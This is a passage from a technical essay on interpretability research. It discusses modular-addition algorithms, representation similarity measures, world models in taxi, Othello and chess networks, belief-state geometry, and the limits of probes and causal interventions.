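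The weights of redundant networks can vary even more without changing the function they compute. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two ways to add units while preserving that function. One is to insert a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The other is to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* also found that if a network has no extra symmetries, one can often work out its weights from its outputs, up to reordering and rescaling. In such cases behaviour fixes the mechanism, but "behaviour" here means the exact output for every real-valued input. Task performance usually involves only a limited set of inputs, and often only the network's top answer for each.

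### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have studied this question most closely in modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and *p* − 1, and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by *p*. With *p* = 12, as on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1.

Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned this task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called its algorithm the "Clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza* and described a second one, the "Pizza". Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* for some whole number *k*. A network usually has several circles, each with a different *k*.

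The Clock adds the two angles. Because

cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,

this requires multiplying features of *a* by features of *b*. A transformer can do that with its attention mechanism, which mixes information from different positions in the input. The result is a point on the circle at the angle of the right answer. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right answer.

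The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint is on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer, and its distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. It can be on either side of the centre, so the network needs absolute values to read off the answer. ReLU units can easily compute these, since |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*). Each candidate's score is roughly the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

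Here are four pairs that add up to 4 on a 12-hour dial:

| Pair | Clock result points to | Pizza midpoint points to | Midpoint's distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | 4 | nowhere | 0 |

The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, though the first pair adds up to 4 on the dial and the second to 8. The Pizza algorithm can't distinguish such pairs with one circle. Other circles help because numbers opposite each other on one may not be opposite on another.

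Zhong and colleagues used *p* = 59 and compared an ordinary transformer with one they had constrained to give both numbers equal attention. Both networks learned to add perfectly. The researchers then developed two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an output score responds to small changes in the network's representations of *a* and *b*. In the Pizza the responses are the same, because only the average of the two representations matters. Distance irrelevance is low if the right answer's score depends mainly on how far apart *a* and *b* are, as it does in the Pizza.

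| | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

They also isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When they trained networks with attention between the two extremes, those with more attention tended to use the Clock, and wider networks switched to it only at higher levels of attention.

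Many networks used neither algorithm in its standard form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, as did only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Distance irrelevance depends only on the output scores, so an observer who can see the scores can tell a typical Clock from a typical Pizza without looking inside the network. The two behave alike only if "behaviour" means the final answer, not the scores.

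### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large modular sum into smaller ones. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists.

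A prime number such as 59 can't be split up like this, but a network can get a similar effect by combining waves of different frequencies. On a 12-hour dial, a wave of frequency 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and the numbers on either side of it 0.87, which is a small margin. A wave of frequency 5 also gives the right answer 1, but it gives 0.87 to the numbers five places away instead. When the two waves are added, the right answer scores 2 and no other number scores more than 1. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies a network needs for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of *p*.

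They trained transformers and simpler layered networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, a sine wave in *a* plus a sine wave in *b* described most units well. Replacing the units' activations with fitted waves left the networks' accuracy intact across a wide range of training settings, although the fits for later transformer layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

McCracken and colleagues compare this shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph. Two programs can both run breadth-first search while storing data differently and compiling to very different machine code. McCracken and colleagues accept that the Clock and the Pizza may be very different circuits, so their claim is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' measurements. The shared algorithm still excludes some possibilities, such as a lookup table with a separate unit for each of the 3,481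 pairs. But the number of frequencies varies between networks. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers use about *p*/2 frequencies, far more than the logarithm would give.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in training. They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza from Zhong and colleagues' collection and looked at all the first-layer units tuned to a single frequency. If attention had added the angles, each possible sum should have appeared as a point on a circle. In both networks, the units instead traced out a filled disc, like the Pizza's midpoints. This part of the dispute is factual, so no choice of equivalence relation will settle it. If they are right, the ordinary transformer doesn't follow the Clock formula, at least in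 that layer.

Their claim that the two designs are nearly the same is less well supported. They trained hundreds of networks and compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero if two sets of measurements have the same distribution. For the input pairs that activate units most strongly, the discrepancy between fixed and ordinary attention was 0.02 to 0.03. For gradient symmetricity it was 0.775, which they label a "very strong difference" in their table, yet they conclude that the designs are very close on every metric.

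They also trained a design that places the two numbers' representations side by side instead of adding them. Its units trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. The torus separates (3, 8) from (8, 3), which the disc merges. The shapes also differ topologically, since only the torus has holes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still group them together because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. Like a homomorphism, such a projection can merge points. It could even send the whole torus to a single point, so the networks' accuracy has to rule out the most trivial members of this group.

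The verdict on the two attention designs depends on what has to match:

| Networks count as the same if they share | Fixed and ordinary attention |
|---|---|
| their final answers | same |
| how scores depend on the distance between the numbers | different in Zhong and colleagues' main pair, overlapping across many networks |
| how scores respond to changes in each number's representation | usually different |
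| the shape traced by first-layer units | same |
| the combination of waves at several frequencies | same |

The relevant row depends on what one wants to predict. For instance, when Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, their Pizza network failed on pairs a certain distance apart, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. To predict a damaged network's errors, one would need to know which type it was, even though both types combine waves.

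A similar dispute concerns networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. McCracken and colleagues recount that Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for both this task and modular addition, based on representing each permutation as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained under the same conditions and reported a different algorithm, in which units respond to sets of related permutations called cosets, such as all those that move the first item to third place. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that a looser kind of coset will cover both tasks and others like them, but they haven't tested the cases in between. Since the networks were trained the same way, the disagreement may come more from how the two teams described them than from differences between the networks.

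*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by estimating whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding one.

### The same picture, organised differently

Networks that draw pictures are a simpler case. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took images from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Users chose the pictures they liked, and the site mutated the networks behind them to produce variations. Users didn't have to aim for a particular picture.

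Kumar and colleagues took one of these networks, which draws a skull, and rewrote it as an ordinary layered network without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The training used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

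Every hidden unit also has a value at each pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing single weights in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing them in the trained one distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues chose which changes to show, but they say their examples are representative, and they published the full set.

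Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it handles the two sides of the skull separately, and "entangled" because changing one feature disturbs others. Parameter symmetries can't explain the difference, because reordering the units would only shuffle their pictures and rescaling would only change the contrast. They report that the trained network also looked disorganised when they examined combinations of units instead of single ones.

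They don't blame gradient descent itself. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley had earlier evolved networks towards fixed target pictures from Picbreeder, and the results were larger than the original networks. The lack of a fixed goal may therefore matter more than the use of evolution. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, and later pictures built on it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding process with AI models choosing the pictures instead of people. The skull network it examined was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for features such as the eyes and mouth.

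The two skull networks agree at every pixel, so a selection process that scores only the picture cannot distinguish between them. A process that also rewards what a network can easily turn into might favour the evolved one. Picbreeder's users applied some of this second kind of selection whenever they continued breeding from pictures that produced interesting offspring.

It is much less clear whether large models are fractured too. Kumar and colleagues compared networks for only three pictures, and each network learned a single picture, so it had little reason to learn what skulls have in common. They acknowledge that training on many skulls might lead a network to unify its representation. For language models, most of their evidence is indirect. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used different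 procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but that doesn't show whether its procedures had merged. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes contrary evidence from Feucht and colleagues, who reported that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours.

### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models become more alike internally as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because they think the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested the hypothesis by measuring whether models place similar items close together.

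Whether two models are "alike" again depends on what the measure ignores. A nearest-neighbour measure finds each item's closest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two models share. Canonical correlation, which Nielsen and colleagues used, measures how well linear maps can match the two models' activations. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the models' complete tables of similarities between items.

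Suppose one model places six words along a line, with cat and dog at 0 and 1, car and lorry at 10 and 11, and apple and pear at 20 and 21. A second model swaps the positions of the animals and the vehicles. Every word keeps its nearest neighbour, but the overall layout is different.

Suppose a model has two ReLU units, and three items produce activations of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). Rescaling the first unit by 10, as in the network at the start of this section, changes the second item to (10, 0). The first item's nearest neighbour was the second item and is now the third, although the model's outputs haven't changed.

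| Measure | Differences it ignores | Swapped groups | Rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nearest neighbour | any that leave each item's nearest neighbour the same | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Canonical correlation | any invertible linear map | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Neither of the first two measures is always stricter than the other, since each gives a perfect match in some cases where the other doesn't. Two closely related measures are SVCCA and Procrustes distance. SVCCA discards the directions in which the items vary least, then applies canonical correlation. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of points to fit the other as well as possible and measures the remaining mismatch, so rotations and reflections don't affect it either. None of the five measures depends on the order of the units.

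Evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis depends on how similarity is measured. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that similarity scores can rise just because models are larger or because researchers combine results from many layers. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance. After the correction, the tendency for larger models to be more alike largely disappeared for CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance but remained for measures based on neighbours. Larger models were more alike in which items they represented as close together, but similarity in how close those items were didn't increase in the same way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise says that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured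 by the overlap between nearest neighbours.

This is weaker than what Huh and colleagues' own theory would lead one to expect. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains, they describe an ideal model in which the dot product of the representations of two events *a* and *b* equals

log(*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))),

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as chance would predict, so the dot product is log 5, or about 1.6. Two models that achieved this exactly would have the same dot products for all pairs of events. Their representations could then differ only by a rotation or reflection, so all distances would match. Gröger and colleagues' results suggest that current models either are still far from this ideal or are converging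 on something else.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* also objects that the probabilities of events in the world aren't a representation, so representations can't converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the separate concern that some of the measured similarity may come from accidental correlations between activations. The correction for chance reduces that concern for the neighbour measures, but it doesn't show that either model uses the shared neighbourhoods in its computations.

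If the neighbour results hold up, two items that are close together in one capable model will probably be close together in another. That goes beyond Nayebi's convergence result, which allows any invertible recoding, so any item could be next to any other. We still couldn't predict which units carry the information, or whether a linear probe trained on one model could be adapted to the other.

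## What can be predicted about the inside of a trained network?

Good performance alone doesn't show which units in a network carry its knowledge. It can support weaker predictions, and their content depends on the reading:

| Reading | What it predicts | What would refute it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The network makes nearly the best choices on the tested kind of task | Poor choices on new tasks of that kind | Choices on other kinds of task, and everything inside the network |
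| Model | Histories that call for different choices leave the network in different internal states | Two such histories leading to the same state in a network that still performs well | Where and in what code the network stores the difference, what else it stores, and how it uses any of this |
| Physical | A particular part does a particular job, and a tool built for one network works on another | An equally good network with different parts, or a tool that doesn't carry over | What those parts do on other tasks |

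Under the model reading, we can safely predict that if a network responds differently to two histories, something inside it differs too. This prediction becomes informative when the network has to carry the past in a limited memory, as a recurrent network does. A transformer can instead look back at every earlier token in its input, which already contains every distinction between histories. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that in theory an optimal recurrent network must hold everything relevant to the future in its latent state, but that the implication for transformers is much less obvious.

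### What a network must do before a theorem applies

The theorems about world models and memory assume low regret on a particular family of tests, so general ability isn't enough. Passing law exams, for example, doesn't show that a language model has low regret on bets about which action leads to which state. The tests must also be varied. Nayebi assumes that confident "yes" and "no" cases both come up often enough, because otherwise an agent that always answers "yes" could score well without knowing anything.

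Goals must also be deep enough. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of what shallow tests miss. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 disks, no column is full in about 99.3% of possible boards. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, therefore nearly always makes a legal move. Two boards with different numbers of disks may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a test of only the next move can't show whether a network distinguishes them.

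Conclusions about memory follow only if the agent can't look the information up again when it needs it. Conclusions about matching memories also require the agent to be minimal, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. The theorems about transition kernels assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities and no irreversible mistakes, so they don't cover a robot that can break its own arm.

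A network may meet the conditions for only some parts of its world. Lu and colleagues mention tasks on websites, where success often depends on a single step, such as logging in. Certifying that an agent understands the login page would not show whether it understands the checkout form.

A network that meets every condition may still have a world model that leaves out what would have happened had it acted differently. Suppose pushing a door opens it half the time, and so does pulling it. The transition kernel is the same whether pushing and pulling work on the same occasions or on opposite ones. Nayebi proves that, in general, the kernel doesn't determine the answers to such counterfactual questions, so an agent with a perfect kernel need not represent whether pulling would have worked when pushing failed.

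These conditions are all sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails them may still contain an accurate model. A long-running dispute about a map of Manhattan shows this.

### The taxi networks

Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained three transformers to predict the next turn in taxi routes. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third from random walks.

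The researchers based two scores on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, and the compression score measures how well a network follows this rule. The distinction score measures whether the network finds the continuations that are legal from one place but not from another. A low compression score means that the network's behaviour is wrong, not just that it stores more than it needs. For instance, the four-state machine for even numbers has separate states for counts 0 and 2, but it would pass because it gives the same outputs after both.

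| | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turns that are legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Current intersection readable by a linear probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 6% | 4% | 100% |
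| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The detours in the table are adversarial: they replace the network's chosen turn with the legal turn that it ranked lowest.

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. The random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to routes from the real map, at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

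In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a largely accurate map inside the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations whenever the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions in activation space identified the taxi's position on new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

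They then tested whether the network uses these directions. For a taxi one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its real intersection and added the direction for another intersection, also one move away but requiring a different turn. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the turn that suited the false position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and 0% without the edit.

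The network also represents the streets, though less completely. When the researchers injected an intersection's direction and then fed in a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets. Beckmann and colleagues call the correspondence a structural isomorphism, but "approximate match" would be safer, since even a homomorphism has to preserve every transition.

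The network can have the map and still make illegal turns because its representations of intersections interfere with one another. The directions that represent more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, this interference can make a wrong intersection more active, and the network then picks a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but may be illegal at the true one. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its goal, which almost never happens in training but often happens after repeated detours.

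The compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network's activations showed the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The failures arose later, during long continuations. Strengthening the correct direction after each move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under detours from 63% to 72%. This partial improvement suggests that localisation is not the only problem.

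The original conclusion is better supported for the other two networks. Position could be read from them with at least 90% accuracy at only 13% and 17% of intersections. This is consistent with the probe results in the table, which average over moments in rides and so may mostly reflect busy intersections. Both networks give almost perfect directions on the routes they were trained for, so that task doesn't require much of a map.

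The random-walk network, by contrast, has a map and uses it, but it performs so poorly under heavy detours that a theorem based on low regret implies little about it. It would be wrong to infer from these failures that it has no map.

The taxi networks are also relevant to the physical reading. A narrower network with the same number of layers, also trained on random walks, learned an equally readable map. But the map was easiest to read at layer 40 instead of layer 18, and edits to the taxi's position worked best at layer 31 instead of layer 11. A researcher who reused the layer choices from one network on the other would have looked in the wrong layers.

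### Testing a network by what it learns next

Another way to find out whether a network has a model of the world is to train it further and see how it generalises. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this with a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the state of the world. If the network has learned to rely on that state, it should give the same answer to two inputs that share a state, and often different answers to two inputs that don't. The test depends only on which inputs share a state, so, unlike a linear probe, it gives the same result for any invertible recoding of the state.

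Their main example is planetary motion. A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated solar systems and predicted the planets' next positions with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. The formulas that best fitted its predictions, one of which was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, differed between samples of solar systems.

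A selection theorem would predict some of this failure. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a network can predict paths well without computing that mass, even though the force is proportional to it. But the path does depend on the planet's distance from the sun, which three of the five fitted formulas left out.

The result shows that the network doesn't readily use the relevant quantities when learning a new task from limited data, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for the failure unclear and tries to find it. The architecture may be part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that had Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

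### Belief states in transformers

The results on belief states support the model reading more strongly. Shai and colleagues generated data from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and emit a symbol at each step. An ideal observer can't see the hidden state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state.

One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Here are the ideal observer's beliefs after different inputs, starting with no idea where in the cycle the process is:

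| Digits seen | Chance that the next step is "0", "1", "random" | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. A network trained only to predict the next digit still benefits from distinguishing them, because the difference will affect the correct prediction one step later.

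A belief about three hidden states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for a process called Mess3, an ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to predict those beliefs from its 64 final activations. The predictions formed the same fractal, even when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

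In a second process, each pair of random digits is followed by a digit that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-digit predictions (*R*² = 0.31). The whole arrangement of belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

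The theory behind these experiments explains why a good predictor needs the information in the beliefs, but not why a linear map should be able to read it. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without laying out its beliefs linearly. Perfect performance therefore doesn't guarantee the linear layout, which is an empirical finding about networks trained by gradient descent.

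Later work found that training also affects which version of a belief a network stores. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) used data generated by five separate parts. If each part has three states, a joint belief assigns probabilities to 3⁵ = 243 combinations. It needs 242 numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1. If the parts are independent, ten numbers are enough, two for each part, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint ones. The networks ended up with the ten-dimensional version. Multiplication isn't linear, so a linear probe for the joint probabilities could fail on a network that has all the information needed to calculate them.

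Shai and colleagues didn't test whether their network uses its beliefs to make or update predictions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) tested this in transformers that predict the behaviour of two interacting agents. The researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief it would have had after a different input, then compared its predictions with those probability theory gives for the edited beliefs. They report that beliefs can be replaced separately for each agent. Blending two beliefs in varying proportions also worked, which suggests that the network has learned a general rule connecting beliefs to predictions instead of memorising cases.

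*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this to a general-purpose language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which learned the hidden process from examples in its prompt. When the researchers replaced the model's belief, its predictions usually fitted the new belief better than the one implied by its real input. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how the beliefs arise, and interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs.

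### Boards and plans

The best-known early evidence of this kind comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2023), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules. A nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. The edits reduced errors from 2.68 to 0.12 per position, and they worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

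Linear probes did much worse at first, because Li and colleagues had labelled each piece black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can read the same information if the pieces are labelled "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A piece is black if it is mine and it is black's turn, or if it is yours and it is white's turn. Linear probes fail on this either-or pattern, as in the example of the four doors.

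How well such a network tracks the board also depends on its training data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied their scores to two of Li's networks that had looked alike on older tests. The one trained on synthetic games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after forced moves. The one trained on championship games did badly on both scores and failed immediately after forced moves.

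In the 2025 test, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. Across the networks they tested, generalisation followed the set of legal moves more closely than the board. The taxi network has a milder form of this tendency, as it represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues found that this similarity helps the network, since confusing two such intersections seldom leads to an illegal turn, and that each intersection still has its own direction. A network that leans towards legal moves may therefore still have a finer model.

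*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Erik Jenner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network that suggests moves in the chess program Leela plans ahead, which takes more than representing the current board. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activations on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its current move.

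Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's designers hadn't given it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The researchers used probes to read from its activations which way it expected to move and push boxes, and they changed its behaviour by writing a different plan into those activations.

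No selection theorem predicted these plans, because in a small world a lookup table can choose actions just as well without planning. The chess and Sokoban results show that training sometimes produces planning anyway, but they cover only two agents in games with fixed rules and don't establish how common such planning is.

### Testing for a homomorphism

Probes and interventions test different parts of the claim that a homomorphism maps a network's activations onto a model's states.

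A machine for the even-number task could have a dial that counts 1s modulo 4, and a lamp that lights up when the count is odd but that nothing else in the machine responds to. A probe could read perfectly from either one whether the count is odd or even. Switching the lamp on or off changes no output, so the machine doesn't use it. Turning the dial one step changes every later output, but turning it two steps changes none, because an even count stays even and an odd count stays odd.

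Researchers apply the same idea to networks. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If those activations stand for a variable in the model, the output should change exactly as if that variable had been changed. This is the basis of causal abstraction. As *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) explains, causal scrubbing also tests the converse, that changes which don't affect the supposed variable should not affect the behaviour either. Turning the dial two steps is a test of this kind.

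Even when a network uses a quantity, a probe can find a direction that encodes the quantity but has little effect on the output. Suppose one unit holds a belief *b* with a little noise, another holds exactly *b*/1000, and the network's output depends only on the first. A probe trained only to minimise error will multiply the second unit by 1,000 and ignore the first. It will read the belief perfectly, but editing the activations along its direction will have almost no effect on the output. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, steers the probe towards the first unit.

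*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines this risk in the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues trained, where one can calculate the correct output after any change of belief. It concludes that unregularized probes favor "intervention-unfaithful" features. The taxi study found a related difference between two kinds of direction, both of which could be used to read the taxi's position with at least 98% accuracy. Averaged directions changed the network's next turn in 93% of scenes, while directions from linear probes did so in at most 59%.

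Interventions also have a weakness, because their results depend on how much freedom the researcher has in choosing the map. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They also trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights. The maps passed every interchange test for the task of identifying which person a sentence refers to, although the models couldn't do the task.

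The reason is that a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself. If every input produces different activations, the map can identify the input, calculate the value that the algorithm would have at that point, and choose activations that make the network produce the required output. This is close to Putnam's argument about the rock, and Chalmers's demand for correct counterfactuals doesn't rule it out, because the map supplies those too. Sutter and colleagues conclude that we can learn little from causal abstraction without assumptions about how networks encode information.

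One response is to make such assumptions and defend them. Requiring a linear map rules out most spurious matches, but the hand-built transformer shows that it may also rule out a real model. Another response is to add controls. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* uses data from a known process, requires a proposed set of states to predict transitions it wasn't fitted to, and compares the trained network with an untrained one. If the method finds the same structure in both networks, the structure probably comes from the map.

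The taxi study shows why such a comparison matters. A linear formula could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude from the trained network's directions with an *R*² of 0.988 at its best layer. With random weights, the figure for latitude was still 0.534. Beckmann and colleagues base their case on the edits to the network's position, and don't claim that it uses these coordinates. The directions used for the edits were simple averages, which left little room for the method itself to solve the task.

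### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation of a trained network can meet the usual standards in interpretability. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits (subsets of a network's parts) could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

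For example, suppose a network's task is to report whether exactly one of two switches is on. One circuit might check that at least one switch is on and that they aren't both on. Another might check separately whether only the left switch is on and whether only the right one is. If the network contains both circuits, either is enough to reproduce its outputs, and a researcher who stops after finding one will miss the other.

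Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a network may not always need to be unique. If it correctly predicts what the network will do and how to change it, it can be useful even if other explanations are equally good. Anyone who thinks understanding requires a single explanation needs stricter criteria than the ones Méloux and colleagues tested.

This reply works only for the interventions that an explanation covers. The two circuits for the switches predict the same output for every input, but they predict different results if a part that belongs to only one of them fails. Rival explanations can also be the same at a coarser level, as some researchers argue is true of the two algorithms for modular addition.

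### Looking for beliefs and goals

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system believes that someone is watching it. Unless the system has done well on tasks where being watched mattered, a selection theorem gives them no reason to expect its internal state to differ when it is watched. Even if the system has done well on such tasks, the theorem doesn't predict which layer they should examine or whether a linear probe will work, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the belief is absent. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the system may not use it. If editing that information inside the network changes the system's behaviour in the expected way, the system uses it, at least in the situations tested.

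Edits also help to show whether the network itself uses the knowledge that researchers find in it. After each edit, the taxi network carried out the rest of the calculation itself, whereas a separate program did the planning with the world models that Letcher and colleagues extracted.

Goals are harder to find, because many utility functions lead to the same choices. The taxi network suggests that it is more practical to look for whatever mechanism turns a destination into actions than for a particular utility function.

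Beckmann and colleagues found that the network represents the direction from the taxi to its destination as an angle on a circle. They call this the goal compass. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. They also found a direction in the network's activations that controls how directly the taxi heads for its goal, from aimless wandering to the shortest route.

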